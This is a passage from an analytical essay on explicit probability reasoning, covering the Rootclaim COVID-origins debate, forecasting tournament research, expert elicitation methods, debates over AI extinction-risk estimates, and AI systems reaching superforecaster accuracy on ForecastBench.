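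The table shows where the two men disagree. Unwin thinks that without God, goodness could only be a practical convenience, while Shermer thinks evolution explains why people have a moral sense. But the calculation gives a reader no way to choose between Unwin's 10 and Shermer's 0.5. Richard Dawkins, quoted in *You must be kidding, Mr Unwin* (2006), objected that the six weights were only Unwin's personal judgements turned into numbers. Unwin admitted that his result had a subjective element. The 67% is stated to two digits, but moving natural evil one step up the scale, from 0.1 to 0.5, would raise it to 91%. Times Higher Education nevertheless reported the result as betting odds, next to a bookmaker's odds on the next election and on Leeds United's relegation.

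### The Rootclaim debate

Far more evidence is available on the origin of COVID-19. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, China, home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre of coronavirus research. Many of the first known patients had links to the city's Huanan seafood market, where some stalls sold live wild animals. The virus may have spread to people from an animal, at the market or elsewhere, or it may have escaped from a laboratory. In 2025 a World Health Organization report called an animal origin the best supported hypothesis but said the question would remain inconclusive without more data. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes the report in *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025).

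Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, has been developing Rootclaim's method since 2016. It applies Bayes' rule with a prior based on statistics where they exist, and pulls extreme ratios towards 1 to allow for mistakes in the analysis. *Practically-A-Book Review* describes Rootclaim's attempt to work out whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. The prior is 14.32%, the rate among Russian men in their sixties. Putin's healthy habits, regular public appearances and full head of hair lower it, while his swollen face raises it sixfold. After all the adjustments, the probability is 14%.

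Rootclaim also concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on it. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted, although the stake was a large part of his savings. They agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about a hundred hours of work. The debate ran for fifteen hours over three sessions, which covered the early cases, the virus's genetics, and how to combine the evidence. The judges ruled separately, and both decided in favor of Miller, who had argued for an animal origin.

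Both judges also published a probability calculation, but neither relied on it. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasons before adding his, and said he wasn't convinced it was an appropriate way to estimate the answer. Van Treuren reasoned intuitively as well as numerically and was relieved when the two approaches agreed. He had tried hard to avoid hidden bias, but he thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity" and tend to hide intuition in the choice of data and values.

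### Six calculations from the same debate

Alexander compared the judges' calculations with those of the two debaters, his own, and one by Daniel Filan, who had also watched. A reader's comment in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander's follow-up post, lists the totals as powers of ten. As odds, they are roughly:

| Analyst | Role | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | Debater | 500:1 for a laboratory |
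| Alexander | Viewer | 16:1 for an animal |
| Filan | Viewer | 25:1 for an animal |
| Van Treuren | Judge | 320:1 for an animal |
| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300:1 for an animal |
| Miller | Debater | 500 million trillion to 1 for an animal |

Alexander counted 23 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) between the extremes, or about seven without Miller. Among the four people who hadn't taken a side, he put the range at a factor of 50. The totals above instead give about six orders of magnitude without Miller and a factor of 80 among the four.

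The figure of 23 exaggerates the real disagreement. Miller had multiplied about twenty items without allowing for links between them, in response to odds of 700 million to one that Wilf had mentioned during the debate. He later persuaded Alexander that his numbers were entirely a joke at Rootclaim's expense. The factor of 50 is more worrying, because those four people had just watched the same fifteen hours of argument, which should have brought their numbers closer together. A difference that large can turn 80% into 7%. It mattered little here only because all four strongly favored the same conclusion.

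Alexander's first calculation, which contained errors, gave a 99.999% probability of an animal origin, but he planned to ignore it and keep his own estimate of about 90%. The corrected calculation gave 95%, and he called its closeness to his own estimate a coincidence.

### Discounted and undiscounted ratios

Wilf's main complaint about the judges' arithmetic was that the two sides had made different allowances for their own possible mistakes. Miller argued that about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first known case would be a market worker. Wilf's strongest evidence was the furin cleavage site, a short insertion in the virus's genome that helps the virus infect human airways. He said he could have put the chance that the site evolved naturally at one in a million, but he used 1 in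 20 because his reasoning about the virus might be wrong.

Suppose these were the only two pieces of evidence, and treat each figure as a likelihood ratio. If neither side discounts, the evidence favours a laboratory by 100:1. If only Wilf discounts, it favours an animal by 500:1. The two results differ by a factor of 50,000 without any disagreement about viruses or markets. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, said that when the judges couldn't decide which side was right about an item, they used some average of the two sides' numbers, which rewarded the side with the more extreme ones.

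Alexander agreed that people should rarely trust a ratio of 10,000 outside a well-understood field. He also accepted Wilf's point that such ratios shouldn't turn up on both sides of a question. If they do, a 1 in 10,000 coincidence has happened whichever side is right, and a mistake in the analysis is a more likely explanation. But he couldn't find a rule for how far to discount such ratios. Wilf advised using the probability of the best explanation for why one might be wrong. Alexander couldn't think of a good explanation in this case, and didn't know whether that meant using 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. Too much humility also leads to absurd results. Someone who lists 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1% chance, will conclude that it has only a 37% chance of rising.

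Alexander then made the same mistake in the other direction. At Wilf's request, he used Rootclaim's discounted figures in the comparison, but he kept Miller's undiscounted ones. This made Miller's estimates look wild next to Wilf's, and Alexander apologised for it in the follow-up. He made this mistake despite being an experienced writer who had exchanged about a hundred emails with both men, so readers who see only two columns of ratios are unlikely to notice that the columns follow different conventions.

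### Wilf's case against the verdict

Wilf thinks the judges were wrong about both the virus and the arithmetic. Replying to Alexander in *COVID origins debate*, Wilf (2024) argued that everything depends on the market evidence. Without it, he said, even Alexander's table gives a 94% probability of a laboratory origin.

Wilf argues that Miller's 1 in 10,000 is only the probability of the market cluster if the virus leaked, and that a likelihood ratio also needs the probability of the cluster if the virus came from an animal. He puts that second probability below 3%, because the first SARS virus spread to people mostly at restaurants and other places that handled wildlife. That lowers the ratio from 10,000 to 300. He then argues that a leaked virus is more likely to surface at a crowded seafood market than at a random place. Several countries that had eliminated COVID-19 later had outbreaks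 that began in seafood markets, with no animal involved. He therefore thinks it overconfident to put the probability of the cluster after a leak at less than 1%, and with 3% against 1% the ratio is only 3.

Alexander disputes both steps. He quotes papers from 2004 and 2006 that named China's live-animal markets as likely sources of new epidemics, so the location wasn't a surprise. He also says that investigators traced most of the later market outbreaks to imported frozen food or migrant workers, which couldn't explain the first outbreak because there was no infected place to import from yet. He still lowered his own ratio from 10,000 to 500. That reduction included a factor of five for how strongly Wilf held his position, which is a sensible allowance for error but isn't based on evidence about markets.

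This is the best evidence in the affair for Karnofsky's view that using numbers exposes assumptions. Fifteen hours of argument come down largely to one ratio, which depends on two probabilities that people can investigate. Yet Alexander couldn't trace exactly why Wilf was so sure he was wrong. Wilf blamed the verdict partly on Miller's remarkable memory and speed, and wanted any future debate to be in writing. Rootclaim's updated analysis, published by the end of the debate, gave a laboratory leak a higher probability than before.

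Correcting the judges' ratios might not have changed the result in any case, since both said that their calculations were a supplement.

### Levin's 14,900 to 1

A calculation based on data can look less subjective than the debaters' estimates. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2025), the economist Andrew Levin starts from even odds and multiplies ratios of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of about 14,900:1 for a laboratory leak. He published the code and data.

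The ratio of 2.3 is for the pandemic having started in China. Levin puts the probability of that at 43.6% if the virus leaked from a laboratory somewhere in the world, and 19.4% if it came from wildlife. The 19.4% is China's share of the people who live within the range of bats known to carry SARS-related viruses. For the 43.6%, he counts each country's papers on bat coronaviruses and divides by its income per head, as a rough measure of laboratory safety. This index gives Madagascar, with one paper, 5.6% of the world's risk, and the United States, with 62, 8.8%. The index is crude, but that has little effect on the ratio. Counting papers alone would give about 1.6, and leaving out countries with a single paper would give 2.9.

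The factor of 20 is for the outbreak starting in Wuhan rather than elsewhere in China, and here Levin's choices matter more. About a fifth of the Chinese researchers on those papers worked in Wuhan, so he puts the chance that a leak in China would happen there at 20%. For an animal origin he uses 1%, Wuhan's share of China's population, because he argues that the only plausible carriers on sale, raccoon dogs, were wild animals with no special connection to the city. Alexander had already disputed this premise when a commenter raised it. He said the survey in question found only that some of the animals had wounds that suggested trapping, and that the province had dozens of raccoon dog farms.

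Together, Levin's two steps imply that about 0.2% of such natural outbreaks would start in Wuhan. Wilf, who also argued for a laboratory, used 1.5%, which he got by dividing Wuhan's population by the urban population of East Asia. Miller divided by the urban population of South China and used 3%, but later said the figure could be 10% because Wuhan was a hub of the wildlife trade. With Levin's probability of about 8.7% for a leak in Wuhan, the location favours a laboratory by 45:1 on his own figure for natural outbreaks, by about 6:1 on Wilf's and by about 3:1 on Miller's 3%. On Miller's 10%, it slightly favours an animal origin.

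To get the 27, Levin divides central Wuhan into squares of about one square kilometre and fits two statistical models of where the December patients with no known link to the market lived. In his market model, the risk depends on population density and on distance from earlier cases linked to the market. His laboratory model has a separate term for the southeast bank of the Yangtze, where several laboratories stand, and it fits better by a factor of 27. When he leaves population density out of the market model, to test a claim by earlier researchers, the factor becomes 560 million. Both market models are versions of "the virus came from the market", and a third version that allowed for an early customer carrying the virus across the river would probably fit better than either.

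The 12 concerns which stallholders fell ill. None of the seven who had symptoms by 20 December worked at a stall that sold wildlife.

The prior hardly affects the conclusion, since the same ratios still give 149:1 in favour of a laboratory when the starting odds are 1:100 against. But none of the four ratios covers the fact that dominated the Rootclaim debate, that an early cluster appeared at a wildlife market at all. Including Miller's factor of 10,000 for that fact would reduce the odds from 14,900:1 to 1.5:1. The comparison is rough because the items overlap, but it shows how much the result depends on which evidence is included. Levin also leaves the genetic evidence out of his calculation and suggests that readers who find it convincing could choose a different prior.

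In July 2024, Levin presented preliminary results at the Hoover Institution that put the odds in favour of a lab origin for COVID-19 at 100,000,000:1, according to the economist Scott Sumner in *Three Bayesian estimates*. Six months later, Levin's odds were almost 7,000 times smaller. Sumner had looked at essentially the same data and favoured a market origin by 10:1.

### Gelman's difficulty and the replies

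Gelman said he didn't know when a colleague asked him whether Levin's analysis was sound. In his post, *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, he attributed the problem more to the likelihoods than to the priors. "Lab leak" and "market leak" each cover several scenarios, which makes each what statisticians call a composite hypothesis. In a lab leak, the virus could have been a natural sample or a modified one. In a market leak, an animal could have infected someone at the market or on a distant farm.

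The likelihood of a finding under an animal origin depends on how much weight each possible route gets, because each route makes different evidence likely. Suppose a finding is 50% likely if the virus came from an animal at the market and 1% likely if it came from an animal elsewhere. Someone who considers the two routes equally probable will calculate that the finding is 25.5% likely given an animal origin. Someone who gives the market route a 10% probability will get 5.9%. These weights are priors too, but a reader who sees only the final likelihood ratio can't see them.

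The physicist Michael Weissman, whose own Bayesian analysis favours a laboratory, defended Levin in the comments but agreed "absolutely" about composite hypotheses. His remedy is to split them, separating the market from other animal routes and modified viruses from unmodified ones. He also pointed out that Levin's analysis is specifically about the market version. If so, the 14,900:1 figure doesn't apply to animal origins in general, because evidence against the market counts much less against the possibility that an infected farmer or trader brought the virus to Wuhan.

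Gelman's other difficulty was choosing what counts as data, and Weissman's work is an example. Two enzymes cut the virus's genome at points that form a pattern that would suit assembly in a laboratory. By Weissman's count, the pattern occurs in about 1 in 600 natural coronaviruses. He left it out at first, because people who search a genome for oddities will find some. He added it after drafts of a 2018 grant proposal involving the Wuhan institute were released, because the drafts described similar plans. A critic replied that the same cutting points exist in the virus's natural relatives, and quoted the virologist Ralph Baric, who had helped write the proposal, calling the claim "pathetic". Weissman answered that even if he treated all the shared points as natural, the pattern's probability would be below 2.8%. At 2.8%, the largest possible ratio falls from 600 to 36.

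Gelman rejected one commenter's charge that such analyses aren't science, and thought it reasonable to publish them for epidemiologists to criticise. But when he returned to the subject in August 2025, he still couldn't judge the inputs, because he knew nothing about viruses. He leaned towards the World Health Organization's view and said openly that he was relying on its authority. This is a serious problem for the argument that stating numbers explicitly opens them to scrutiny, because Gelman is an expert on Bayesian statistics and yet couldn't say whether a ratio should be 2 or 200. He thought a qualified person could reconcile the rival analyses, but might not want to spend the time. A reconciliation he had co-written on another subject had received two citations in three years.

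The inputs remain in dispute. Weissman (2026) criticizes the best-known study of where the early patients lived, and in his *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* he says that Alexander got the Bayesian argument wrong line by line.

### Testing the method instead of the verdict

None of this settles who is right about the virus, including the two judges' agreement with Miller. It also doesn't show that people would do better without numbers. Alexander points out that someone who is 99% sure the virus came from a laboratory and someone who is 99% sure it came from an animal already differ by a factor of about 10,000 in their odds, and ordinary arguments are full of such people. Nobody recorded what the six analysts would have concluded without multiplying probabilities, so there is no unaided group to compare them with.

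Rootclaim's record on other questions doesn't help much. The first item it lists is its conclusion that rebels carried out a chemical attack in Syria, contrary to the view of Western governments. Rootclaim says later evidence proved this correct, but that evidence is a report by volunteer investigators with some connection to Rootclaim, and according to Alexander it hasn't changed the view of governments or the press. Unlike a Brier score, such a record consists of the analyst's own later opinion.

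Alexander proposed a test that works even if nobody knows the answer. Wilf would train five people in the method, have each analyse the same question alone, and compare their probabilities. Rootclaim replied that this wouldn't convince a wide audience, and Alexander answered that Wilf should want to know for himself. If the five answers were far apart, the result would depend on who did the analysis. Close agreement would be harder to interpret, since five people with the same teacher, or five copies of the same language model, might share a bias.

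## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels show about numerical judgement

In forecasting tournaments, unlike in the dispute over COVID-19, thousands of people answer the same questions, and the correct answers are known within months. The richest data come from the Good Judgment Project, the team run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers that won IARPA's tournament. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a particular date. They could use any method they liked, so their results are good evidence about how well people state probabilities, but only indirect evidence about how well they calculate them from a prior and likelihood ratios.

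### Whether fine distinctions carry information

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success", and he took that as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story as an example of the harm vague words can do. Many intelligence professionals still think numbers are worse. In a leading textbook, Mark Lowenthal warns that numbers suggest a precision nobody has, and asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

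Friedman and colleagues tested this objection on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three bins, 70% and 95% both become 83%. Two bins roughly match phrases like "we judge that", three match low, moderate and high confidence, and seven match an official scale that runs from "remote" to "almost certain". If the finer detail were only noise, discarding it would not worsen the scores, and might improve them by pulling overconfident forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

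The table shows how much rounding raised the Brier score on the median question. The superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants each year.

| Number of bins | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 9.9% | 141.7% |

So the detail carried information, and the most accurate people lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed it. Mellers, a co-author, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that in geopolitical forecasting, scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate. For untrained people working alone, however, seven categories did almost as well as whole percentages.

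The superforecasters' losses look larger than they are because their errors were so small to begin with. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the score nearly thirteenfold to 0.005, but both forecasts are excellent. The losses were also concentrated at the ends of the scale. Rounding into seven bins raised superforecasters' scores by an average of 1.8% for probabilities near 50%, and by an average of 86% in the top and bottom bins. Rounding the most extreme forecasts typically made forecasters as a whole very slightly more accurate, probably because some of those forecasts were overconfident.

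Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that forecasts could be rounded into without a detectable loss of accuracy. For superforecasters the average was 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. Their regressions imply only three or four bins for an otherwise average participant. These thresholds are deliberately cautious, so real ability may be somewhat finer. Popular accounts have claimed greater precision. Commoncog's *How the superforecasters do it*, which summarises the book Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that superforecasters lost accuracy even from rounding to the nearest 5 points. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, repeated this but added a note that the right figure may be 10. There is good evidence that the best human forecasters can tell 80% from 90%, but not much evidence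 that they can tell 85% from 87%.

The study compares numerical forecasts with rounded versions of the same forecasts, and no volunteers were randomly assigned to forecast in words. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. All the questions were about the future, whereas many disputed questions, including the origin of COVID-19, are about the past or present. Friedman and colleagues expected people to make finer distinctions about the past and present than about the future, but had no data to check this.

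### How the best forecasters reach their numbers

About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, so luck can't explain most of their success. Much of their method is to find a base rate and then adjust it. When the Good Judgment Project asked trained forecasters which of its principles they had used, only comparison with similar past events was associated with better forecasts. Kokotajlo worries that this may be because questions with an obvious comparison are easier.

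Superforecasters sometimes have to invent a base rate. In 2012, IARPA asked whether French or Swiss scientists would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. There were no statistics on how often exhumed politicians turn out to have been poisoned. According to Commoncog, Tetlock suggested a range of 20% to 80%, which has a midpoint of 50%. He reasoned that the chance was at least 20% because courts had thought the suspicion worth an exhumation, and at most 80% because nobody had found poison before the burial.

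The superforecaster Bill Flack then listed ways polonium could have got there, including someone planting it to frame Israel. Finkelstein and Fairley missed this kind of alternative in the palm-print case. When the Swiss team announced a delay for further tests, Flack guessed that it had found polonium and was ruling out a natural source, and he cautiously raised his forecast to 65%. The Swiss did find polonium. A starting point of 50% chosen this way is as made-up as the 40% in the social media argument, but Flack knew he would be scored. His score was 0.18, better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%.

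Superforecasters also change their forecasts often and by small amounts. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 ordinary forecasters and 175 superforecasters. The ordinary forecasters averaged 2.0 forecasts per question and 20 percentage points per change. Superforecasters, who were by then working in teams, averaged 5.1 forecasts and 11 points. For someone who starts at 40%, a rise of 11 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and a rise of 20 points to 2.25.

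Making smaller updates wouldn't necessarily make a forecaster accurate, because people who made small updates did better from their very first forecast and so had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than others but improved as the question went on. When the researchers recalculated final forecasts as if everyone's updates had been 20% to 30% larger, scores improved by only 0.3%, so forecasters as a group weren't underreacting to news by much. This is a little surprising, because laboratory studies in the 1960s had found that people usually revise their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.

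Averaging estimates also helps. Commoncog quotes Tetlock and Gardner on research in which people assumed their first estimate was wrong, thought about why, and made another. Combining the two improved accuracy almost as much as adding a second person's estimate. A later analysis by Mellers and the statistician Ville Satopää attributed about half of the project's gains from training and teamwork to reduced random error, and only about a quarter to reduced bias. This is consistent with the limits of averaging, which can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

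Few superforecasters seem to multiply likelihood ratios. Commoncog reports that some use Bayes' theorem, while many just shift their estimate by an amount that suits the importance of the news. Many are mathematicians, yet Scott Alexander's review of *Superforecasting* notes that they tend to say they don't explicitly use numbers when forecasting. *Superforecasting Notes*, a reader's summary, gives the example of Tim Minto, the top forecaster of the third season, who never did the Bayesian calculation. All three accounts draw on the same book, so they shouldn't count as independent reports.

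There is better evidence on whether superforecasters are able to do the calculation. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave five textbook problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. On the mammogram problem that Alexander used to defend made-up numbers, 40% of the superforecasters came within one percentage point of the right answer, compared with 18% of the regular forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates. The superforecasters' success rate ranged from 34% to 78% across the five problems. The superforecasters who failed were about as far off as the other participants who failed.

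A person can be among the best forecasters in the tournament and still get a standard Bayes problem wrong. Superforecasters knew Bayes' rule more often than other people, which may partly explain why they forecast well. But knowing the rule may also just reflect intelligence or an interest in such puzzles, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

### Whether splitting a question into parts helps

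Multiplying several estimates splits one hard judgement into easier ones. Superforecasters recommend this, and Commoncog illustrates it with the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about how many piano tuners work in Chicago. One can estimate the number of pianos, how often each needs tuning, how long that takes and how many hours a tuner works. The project's one-hour training course, given to randomly chosen volunteers, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. But the course also covered base rates, averaging and common biases, so the improvement isn't evidence for splitting in particular.

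Experiments on splitting an estimate into parts, with no other aid, have mixed results. In *Judgmental decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten estimation problems to 280 people. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, such as the total number of some common item in a large country. On other problems it often made the estimates worse. This makes sense because a direct guess at a huge, unfamiliar number can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so almost any structure will help. When people already have a reasonable idea of the answer, multiplying several rough guesses can add more error than it removes. In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers and found that splitting improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

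An early proposal by the psychologist Ward Edwards came closest to an explicit probability argument. In the 1960s he and his colleagues had people judge the likelihood ratio of each piece of military news from an imaginary future world, and a computer multiplied the ratios. The resulting odds were far more extreme than those given by people who judged the overall odds themselves. Edwards thought this was because people extract too little certainty from evidence. But the world was imaginary, so the experiment had no real outcomes to show whether the more extreme odds were justified.

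### Expert elicitation

A tournament needs questions that resolve soon. For longer-term questions, such as how far melting ice sheets could raise the sea by 2100, a government may instead use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts when data are lacking. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised the best-known method of testing such experts, the classical model, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

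The organiser mixes the questions that matter with ten or more calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high value, judging that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. About 90% of the true answers should fall between a well-calibrated expert's low and high values.

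Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. With 20 calibration questions, the ideal result is one true answer below the expert's low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. If the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, half the answers fall outside the expert's 90% ranges and the score is about 0.00014.

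Another score measures informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow. The organiser needs this score because an expert can be well calibrated without knowing much, like the forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain every morning. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, ignores anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and takes a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions. Calibration scores vary far more between experts than informativeness scores do, so the expert who missed half the answers would have almost no influence.

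Such poor scores are common. Across 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and 2015, more than two-thirds of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05, mostly because their ranges were too narrow, even though the questions were about their own fields. An expert who gives a range of 40 to 60 with 90% confidence is usually overconfident.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether the weights help by setting them with some of each study's calibration questions and scoring the panels on the rest. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted panel in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The equally weighted panel was better calibrated, but the weighted panel won because its answers were about twice as informative.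 Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might therefore reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke was also testing his own method.

Other procedures emphasise discussion more. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down their judgements privately, discuss their differences with a facilitator, and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", also starts with private estimates and a discussion, but each expert then revises their numbers privately and the organiser averages them. Both make experts commit to an estimate before they know what the group thinks, which makes it harder to adjust it towards a popular answer. Who takes part may matter more than which procedure is used. Atanasov (2023) describes recent work in which the forecasters' skill affected a crowd's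 accuracy more than the method of questioning them or combining their answers.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who ran many expert elicitations on energy and climate, supports the method but lists several ways of misusing it in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). Officials may be tempted to use it as a cheap alternative to research, but it isn't cheap when done properly, and it should build on the best research available. People who know a subject well can't necessarily predict it, and on some topics nobody has the knowledge to support a prediction. Morgan is also wary of automatically combining the judgements of experts who disagree. If half a panel puts a risk at 1% because of one theory, and the other half puts it at 30% because of another, the average is 15.5%, which nobody on the panel believes.

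### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

It is hard to choose calibration questions for a disputed question about the distant future. An organiser can test a climate scientist on last year's ice measurements, but no past event is much like the extinction of humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tried to get round this problem by bringing together people who were credible for different reasons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting by 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

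Participants first forecast alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Because prizes could not be paid out after human extinction, they also rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting other participants' answers.

At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The organisers reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Hickman, who used to work at the institute, says in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement about AI to basic differences in worldview.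 In terms of Bayes' rule, the groups assigned different likelihood ratios to the same arguments.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate on these questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast.

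Experts did better than superforecasters on the four questions about AI results. On average, experts had given a 24.6% probability to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. How strongly the four results favour the experts' view of AI progress depends on how independent they are. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65:1, while treating the results as a single surprise gives about 2.5:1. The right figure is probably somewhere between, because the results largely reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. The four questions concerned how fast AI improves, which is a different question from whether AI will kill everyone.

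Across all participants, the institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently give high or low estimates. Short-range accuracy, the most obvious basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%, therefore doesn't help. Skill may still matter to such estimates, since 38 questions are few and the participants were already a select group. More questions will resolve in 2030.

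### Using such numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the tournament to argue against basing policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They look at the explanations that participants wrote and find no quantitative models behind the estimates of what powerful AI would do. One participant suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and another that it might leave for space in search of resources.

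If a government acted on such speculation, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, it would burden particular people. Narayanan and Kapoor think a democratic government owes those people a justification that reasonable opponents could accept.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks, and people who think the risk is absurd may be less willing to spend four months discussing it. This self-selection is a reason to doubt the samples, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Later forecasters may also anchor on the tournament's medians, especially if they are rewarded for matching each other. Hickman adds that the two make unquantified forecasts of their own. They say restricting AI development would increase the risk, and she asks by how much.

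Her main reply is that probabilities can be useful even when there are no similar past events. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that said an invasion wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is an impressive record on an unusual event, but the answer came only 75 days after the question opened. That is almost exactly how far ahead the forecasts studied by Friedman and colleagues looked on average, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill on geopolitical questions.

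In Hickman's other example, which is directly about AI, one person puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They agree that a huge AI-enabled cyberattack would raise their estimates. If it happened, the sceptic would move to one in a thousand, but the worried person would move only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had given the attack a 1% chance and the worried person had given it 80%. Writing these probabilities down explains why the same event would affect them so differently.

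However, the sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure. To keep the original one in a million, the sceptic could put the chance of catastrophe after an attack at one in 10,000 at most. Anyone can find this mistake because the sceptic stated the numbers, which supports Hickman. But correcting it only makes the sceptic consistent, and gives no reason to prefer one in a million to 10%.

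Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on such risks, but points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. That seems sensible, given how little the tournaments can establish here. Kokotajlo notes that in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A superforecaster also told Kokotajlo that IARPA had picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, far above most estimates of extinction. Comparisons between AI systems and superforecasters are similarly limited. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data. The superforecasters gave their 0.38% estimate for 2100 to two digits, but their skill at telling 80% from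 90% a few months ahead is no evidence that either digit is right.

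## How accurate and coherent the probabilities given by language models are

AI forecasting systems have probably caught up with superforecasters at predicting short-range events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). On ForecastBench, the institute's continuously updated test, systems give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. Half the questions, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict.

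Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning and give a final probability. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

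AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement, because on dataset questions a machine can look up a data series and calculate a base rate far faster than a person can. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI model had done before.

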